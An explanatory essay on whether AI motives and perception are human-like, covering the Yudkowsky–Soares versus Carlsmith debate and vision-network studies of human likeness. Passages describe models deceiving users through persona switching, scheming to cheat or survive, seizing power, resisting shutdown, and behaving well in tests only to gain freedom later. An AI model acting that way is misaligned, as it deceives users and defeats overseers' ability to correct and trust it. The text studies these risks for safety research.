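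They give a hypothetical example of such behavior. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice, who knows about the Olympics and lies about it. Or it might play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The second model deceives its users even though neither character lies. The two models would give the same answers in training, but a question about both the Olympics and an event in 2023 could distinguish them, because Alice knows about the 2023 event and Bob doesn't.

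## Likeness to human minds

People predict what a human-like character will do from what they know about people. With an AI assistant, this works only as far as the assistant's motives resemble human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI motives won't resemble human ones, and that the difference would be fatal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, replied in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) that an AI can behave safely without human-like motives.

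### The argument from alien motives

Carlsmith sets out the book's central argument in four steps:

1. AIs built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behavior in training.
2. The world such an AI would most like is worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and bring that world about.
4. Building a superintelligent AI with current methods would therefore lead to a world that is worthless by human standards.

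Yudkowsky and Soares compare machine learning to natural selection, which favored people who left more descendants. It produced people who want sex and rich food, and for most of human history those wants led to children. After the invention of contraception, the same wants led to fewer children. Nobody had been pretending to want children. Once people had new options, their drives no longer reliably led to the outcome that selection had favored, much as the CoinRun agents ran past the coin when it was moved.

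Carlsmith calls a motive human-like if it is built from human concepts. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and understood paperclips as people do, would have a human-like motive in this sense. Such an AI could be easy to predict and still be dangerous.

Carlsmith doubts that current training methods are sure to produce alien motives, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Natural selection couldn't make people want reproductive fitness as such, since our ancestors had no concept of it, but a language model has the concept of honesty before its developers start training it to be honest. The model could still understand honesty without caring about it, but having the concept early makes the concept more likely to shape its motives. Researchers also keep finding features inside models that people can recognize, although they are more likely to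 notice familiar features than unfamiliar ones.

In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith described a stronger version of this view, on which the assistant is human-like by default because developers draw its character out of human text. This is close to the persona selection model. It is not entirely reassuring, because a human-like character might react to being in an AI's position as a person would. A person in that position would be in a very strange situation and would have good reason to object to many of the safety measures that developers apply to AIs.

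The two sides also disagree about how to interpret current behavior. Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat bizarre episodes, such as the early behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence of alien motives but don't treat the rarity of such episodes as evidence against them. One commenter on the essay replied that Yudkowsky and Soares already expected today's systems to behave well in most new situations. If good behavior in a new situation has a probability of 95 percent given human-like motives and 90 percent given alien ones, observing it multiplies the odds of human-like motives by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Carlsmith is right that good behavior is evidence, but its strength depends on how likely an alien AI is to behave badly at this stage.

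Carlsmith still finds it plausible that the motives of current systems are alien. In one transcript from research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model deciding whether to cheat on a task kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions". As of late 2025, though, Carlsmith knew of no AI that had schemed because it wanted a world people would find worthless. The known cases of scheming involved more familiar aims, such as finishing a task or surviving.

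### Safe behavior without human motives

In his main reply, Carlsmith accepts that AI motives may be alien and that an AI with alien motives will behave strangely on some inputs. He argues that this leads to catastrophe only if the strange behavior occurs when the AI has a real opportunity to do great harm and takes the form of seeking power.

A small change that people would ignore can make an image classifier label a gorilla as a school bus, so it evidently doesn't recognize objects as people do. It may still label new photographs of cats well enough for practical use. The analogy supports Carlsmith's point that alien processing doesn't rule out good generalization, but it doesn't show that generalization will be good where it matters. D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers, for example, were far less accurate on heavily pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones.

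How much error is tolerable in an AI's motives also depends on what those motives are needed for. If an AI is going to reshape the whole future to suit its values, a small mistake in those values could ruin the result. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI that people could trust to do this. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim instead for AIs that follow instructions and refuse both to seize power and to resist being shut down. By the usual argument for AI takeover, even a sovereign with perfect values would take control, though it would use that control well.

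Carlsmith uses two imagined AIs to show why an AI that refuses certain actions could have slightly alien motives. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. If caring about honesty keeps the first AI from taking power, caring about schmonesty may do the same for the second, as long as the two concepts agree in the cases that matter. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little. If Sally would be honest in some unusual situation, Bob may well be too, even though they would disagree about a few far-fetched examples.

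### Searching for the cases where minds disagree

A questioner at Carlsmith's talk objected that a capable AI will search through many possible plans rather than just respond to whatever situations arise. Such a search tends to turn up unusual options on which similar minds disagree. Golan and colleagues deliberately search for such disagreements, finding images that classifiers label differently even though they agree on nearly all ordinary images.

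Searching through more plans can greatly increase an AI's chance of finding a dishonest one. Suppose that one in every 1,000 possible plans is acceptable to the schmonest AI but dishonest by human standards. An AI that considers a single plan has a 0.1 percent chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 5,000 independent plans has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent, of finding at least one. If the dishonest plans also tend to work better, the AI will tend to choose one of them.

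Carlsmith answers that honest people don't look for the most honest action. They discard dishonest options and then choose among the rest on other grounds. An AI that uses its concept of honesty as a filter is less likely to exploit errors in that concept than an AI that tries to maximize it. But the AI in the example does use schmonesty as a filter, and its search for the best remaining plan still leads it to a case where schmonesty differs from honesty. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem for any AI that pursues a long-term result while obeying restrictions.

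This problem remains even if an AI's concepts are human-like. An AI that was perfectly honest in the human sense could still look for a harmful plan that involves no lies. If its concept of honesty were alien, people would have more trouble guessing where such gaps are.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the comparison with classifiers by arguing that a superintelligent AI's greater intelligence and wider options would constantly put it in situations radically unlike its training, which today's AIs meet only occasionally. Carlsmith replies that developers could separate the increase in intelligence from the increase in options. They could make an AI more capable while it has no chance to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at its new level, and only then give it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that the work never becomes unfamiliar.

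Whether this is feasible depends on how quickly AI improves and whether developers can still judge its work. It also requires that the AI isn't behaving well in tests merely to gain freedom later. Carlsmith has shown that getting from "alien" to "catastrophic" requires an argument about particular inputs, which the book largely lacks. But he grants that alien motives are harder to predict, that a superintelligent AI would have to be far more reliable than an image classifier, and that relying on a superintelligent AI with strange motives would be extremely dangerous.

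### Do networks make the same mistakes as people?

Both sides assume that human-likeness makes a system easier to predict. Researchers can test this assumption more directly for vision than for motives, because they can show people and networks the same pictures. The results show how hard it is to measure human-likeness and to use it for prediction, though they don't reveal what any AI wants.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks with people on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people each saw 1,280 of these pictures, each for a fifth of a second, and chose among 16 categories. Error consistency, the agreement on which pictures are hard after correcting for accuracy, averaged 0.331 between people.

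The researchers paid special attention to CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. It had the best results at the time on Brain-Score, a collection of tests that compare networks with brains and behavior. But its error consistency with people was only 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and 0.080 for AlexNet, an older one from 2012. Its errors were much more like those of ResNet-50, with which it had an error consistency of 0.711.

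More accurate networks weren't consistently more human-like either. Among the sixteen, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like mistakes on silhouettes but less human-like mistakes on ordinary photographs. Accuracy made no difference on line drawings or on the pictures with conflicting textures. But in a 2021 follow-up by Geirhos and others, networks trained on larger and more varied datasets made more human-like mistakes.

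In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) argue that differences in accuracy explain part of both results. Suppose a person labels 90 percent of pictures correctly and a network labels 50 percent correctly. Even if the person correctly labels every picture that the network does, the two will be both right or both wrong on only 60 percent of pictures. Chance would give 50 percent, so their error consistency can't exceed (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2. A network trained on more data is usually more accurate on altered pictures, which raises this limit even if the network doesn't recognize objects in a more human way.

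Qian and colleagues also found that the 2020 study probably overstated how similar networks are to one another. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, and the rule that converted those labels to 16 categories made many networks favor the same categories. With a classifier fitted to the 16 categories instead, the networks no longer looked so unusually alike.

Qian and colleagues' own measure, decision variable correlation, avoids these problems by comparing degrees of confidence. For two kinds of object, such as cars and planes, they find the direction in a system's activity that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction shows how car-like or plane-like it is to the system. The measure captures how similarly two systems position the images within each kind. They applied it to recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images, and to the next-to-last layers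 of networks.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey and the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 networks trained to resist adversarial examples | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and 13 networks trained on larger or more varied datasets | 0.24 |

Among the 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones were less like the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70. The data come from only two monkeys and about 100 neurons in each, and the objects may matter less to monkeys than to people. But the study does not support the idea that vision models automatically become more like primates as they improve, at least in the features they use to tell objects apart.

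### Does likeness predict robustness?

Changing a few pixels in a picture of a gorilla won't make a person see a school bus, so a network that sees more as people do might be harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 vision models. They took each model's results on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks and measured its accuracy under a standard set of attacks at three strengths. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy under attack each average score could account for.

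| Average score | Most variation explained | Attack strengths with a significant relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain activity | 13% | All three |
| Similarity to human behavior | 7.1% | Weakest only |
| Performance on engineering tasks, such as recognizing distorted images | 27% | The two weaker ones |

Explaining 13 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. Performance on engineering tasks, which can be measured without any comparison with brains or people, better predicted robustness against weaker attacks. Many individual behavioral benchmarks were negatively related to robustness against the stronger attacks.

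Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. Most of the best ones involved texture and shape, such as how closely a model matches the brain's early responses to textures, or how often it goes by shape when shape and texture conflict. Hoak and colleagues picked these out after looking at all 106 benchmarks, so some of their success may be luck. Their common theme makes luck less likely, but the same benchmarks would need to be tested on new models. Even if the results hold up, they suggest that robustness goes with one human trait, relying on shape, rather than with human-likeness in general.

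Sucholutsky and Griffiths reported in 2023 that models whose representations better match human judgments also perform better under distribution shifts other than adversarial attacks. They also gave a theoretical reason to expect such models to learn new categories from only a few examples. When people choose the labels, a model that already groups things as people do needs less information to find the boundaries between categories.

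The theory also predicts that models which strongly *disagree* with people should learn quickly. To see why, suppose a model has to say which of two pictures is more like a third, and it agrees with people with probability p. Its answer gives this much information, in bits, about the human answer:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 0.53 when p is 0.9. It is also about 0.53 when p is 0.1, because an answer that is usually the opposite of the human one is as informative as one that usually matches it. Human-like representations can therefore help a model learn from few examples, but they aren't necessary.

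### Likeness or just a better model?

More human-like models might generalize better simply because they are better models. For example, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, compared vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Models that better predicted the brain activity were also more similar to the best-performing model and did better on ImageNet.

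All three measures also rose with model size. The logarithm of the number of weights had a correlation of 0.95 with ImageNet performance, and of 0.51 and 0.62 with the two kinds of similarity. Assuming linear relationships, size alone would produce correlations between similarity and performance of about 0.95 × 0.51 = 0.48 and 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.59, even if being like a brain did nothing to help a model generalize.

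Yu and colleagues propose that the measures rise together because of local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which an image's nearest neighbors spread out in the model's representation. Larger models and larger training sets lower this number, and models with lower values were more brain-like and performed better. This doesn't show that likeness causes good performance. The study also measures "generalization" as accuracy on ImageNet, which doesn't test models trained on ImageNet under unfamiliar conditions.

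Qian and colleagues found the opposite trend with accuracy, perhaps partly because they used a different measure. Yu and colleagues count any information in a network's activity that helps predict the brain's response. Qian and colleagues count only the direction that separates two kinds of object. Larger networks could contain more of the information that brains contain while relying on different parts of it to recognize objects. The studies also used different species and images.

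A better test would change only a network's likeness. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained networks to match activity in monkeys' visual cortex. The networks became harder to fool with adversarial examples, and their behavior became more human-like. This is better evidence that likeness itself has an effect, though it covers only one kind of robustness.

Other evidence of this kind now looks weaker. Earlier work reported that networks with a first stage modeled on the visual cortex were more robust. When Hoak and colleagues tried to include seven such networks, their attacks couldn't run properly because that stage interfered with the gradients used to find harmful changes. The networks may therefore have seemed robust only because the earlier attacks were too weak.

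Adversarial training makes networks much harder to fool, but the networks trained this way in Qian and colleagues' study were no more like the monkeys than ordinary networks were. They were much more like each other, with an average correlation of 0.69, so another robust network would be a better guide to how one of them will behave than a primate would.

### Fitting a model until it looks human

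Before comparing a network with people, researchers often fit a linear map that adjusts the network's representations to match the human data. This is reasonable if the network has the right features in the wrong proportions. But the map can also remove real differences. For example, it could turn network D's representations into network C's by shrinking the coordinate that D multiplies by 10.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the network that fits human data best is the one most like people. They used a collection of about 4.5 million judgments in which people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. Nobody knows which network is really most human-like, so Avitan and Golan created cases where the right answer was known:

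1. They fitted each of 20 vision networks to the human judgments.
2. They used one fitted network to generate artificial judgments, with as much random variation as people's.
3. They fitted all 20 networks again, from scratch, to the artificial judgments.
4. They checked which network best predicted further artificial judgments.

The network that produced the judgments should fit them best. With 100,000 judgments, which Avitan and Golan consider typical of a small-scale experiment, it did so less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it still did so less than 80 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time, so the fits do contain information, but even 4.2 million judgments didn't make them reliable. The errors also followed a pattern, in which a version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly gave the best fit to judgments that other networks had produced.

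Reducing every network to the same number of features didn't help. Restricting the map, or leaving it out, made the true source easier to identify but the networks worse at predicting human judgments. Avitan and Golan conclude that researchers face a trade-off between identifying the source and predicting the judgments. Real studies are harder than these simulations because the human mind is never among the candidates.

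The fitted map also poses a problem for forecasting an AI's behavior, because it is part of the researchers' analysis and not part of the AI. A network combined with a map may predict people's judgments very well, while the network alone still sorts new images differently from people.

Comparisons with brains have a similar problem. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. For most brain regions, several quite different models matched about equally well. With a linear map, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

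Höfling and colleagues then looked at how each region relates to all the others. An early visual region in one person's brain closely resembles the same region in another person's and resembles other regions to varying degrees. This pattern was very consistent from person to person. A model that works like that region should show the same pattern. However, models with equal scores for a region often had very different patterns, and none matched the human pattern as well as people matched each other. Models from the V-JEPA 2 family, which had the highest overall scores, did poorly on this test for most regions.

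A high brain score is enough to predict brain activity on similar videos, but it is weak evidence that a model will respond to something new as a person would. Avitan and Golan suggest testing models on images from outside the original source or on images chosen to make the models disagree, which are more likely to expose differences that a flexible fit hides.

### How people predict each other

People often predict each other well in situations neither has been in before, partly by using their own minds as a guide. Someone who hears that a friend has lost a passport abroad can imagine being in the same position, and the friend will probably want much the same things and think of many of the same solutions. This works when the two minds react to new circumstances in similar ways, which human minds do for several reasons.

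Some predictions about how people will behave rely on shared biology. People get hungry and tired, feel pain, fear death and have only one body. Language models are trained on text about all of this, but training on text about tiredness doesn't make a system tired. Shared biology therefore gives no basis for predicting that an AI will be careless after ten hours of work, or cautious because it could die, although an AI that imitates people may sometimes act as if it were tired or afraid of dying.

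The comparison with humans works better for upbringing. A model trained on human writing learns human languages, concepts and customs, and can usually tell what people mean by an instruction. But people also learn by living with the consequences of their actions, among others who do the same, and a model's later training does not resemble a childhood. This mixture of human and non-human influences may explain why correlations between traits in people only modestly predicted how those traits change together in language models.

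Even complete human-likeness would predict behavior imperfectly. The people in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment had an error consistency of only 0.331 with each other. In the odd-one-out task, one person's choice matched the most common choice among others 67.8 percent of the time. People also know each other mainly from ordinary life, which is weaker evidence of what someone would do with enormous power. Carlsmith points out that few of us would want to make any human being dictator of the universe.

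Long observation carries over best to AI, and it doesn't require the AI to be human-like. Developers can give copies of one model the same task thousands of times, then change one detail and run them again, which nobody can do with a friend. The record is useful only while the system stays the same and doesn't act differently when it detects that it is being observed. Carlsmith compares this to giving an important job to an emulated human brain. An employer who had got to know the emulated person well would be making a mistake by giving them an intelligence-enhancing drug on their first day at work, because the drug might change the mind whose behavior the employer had learned to predict.
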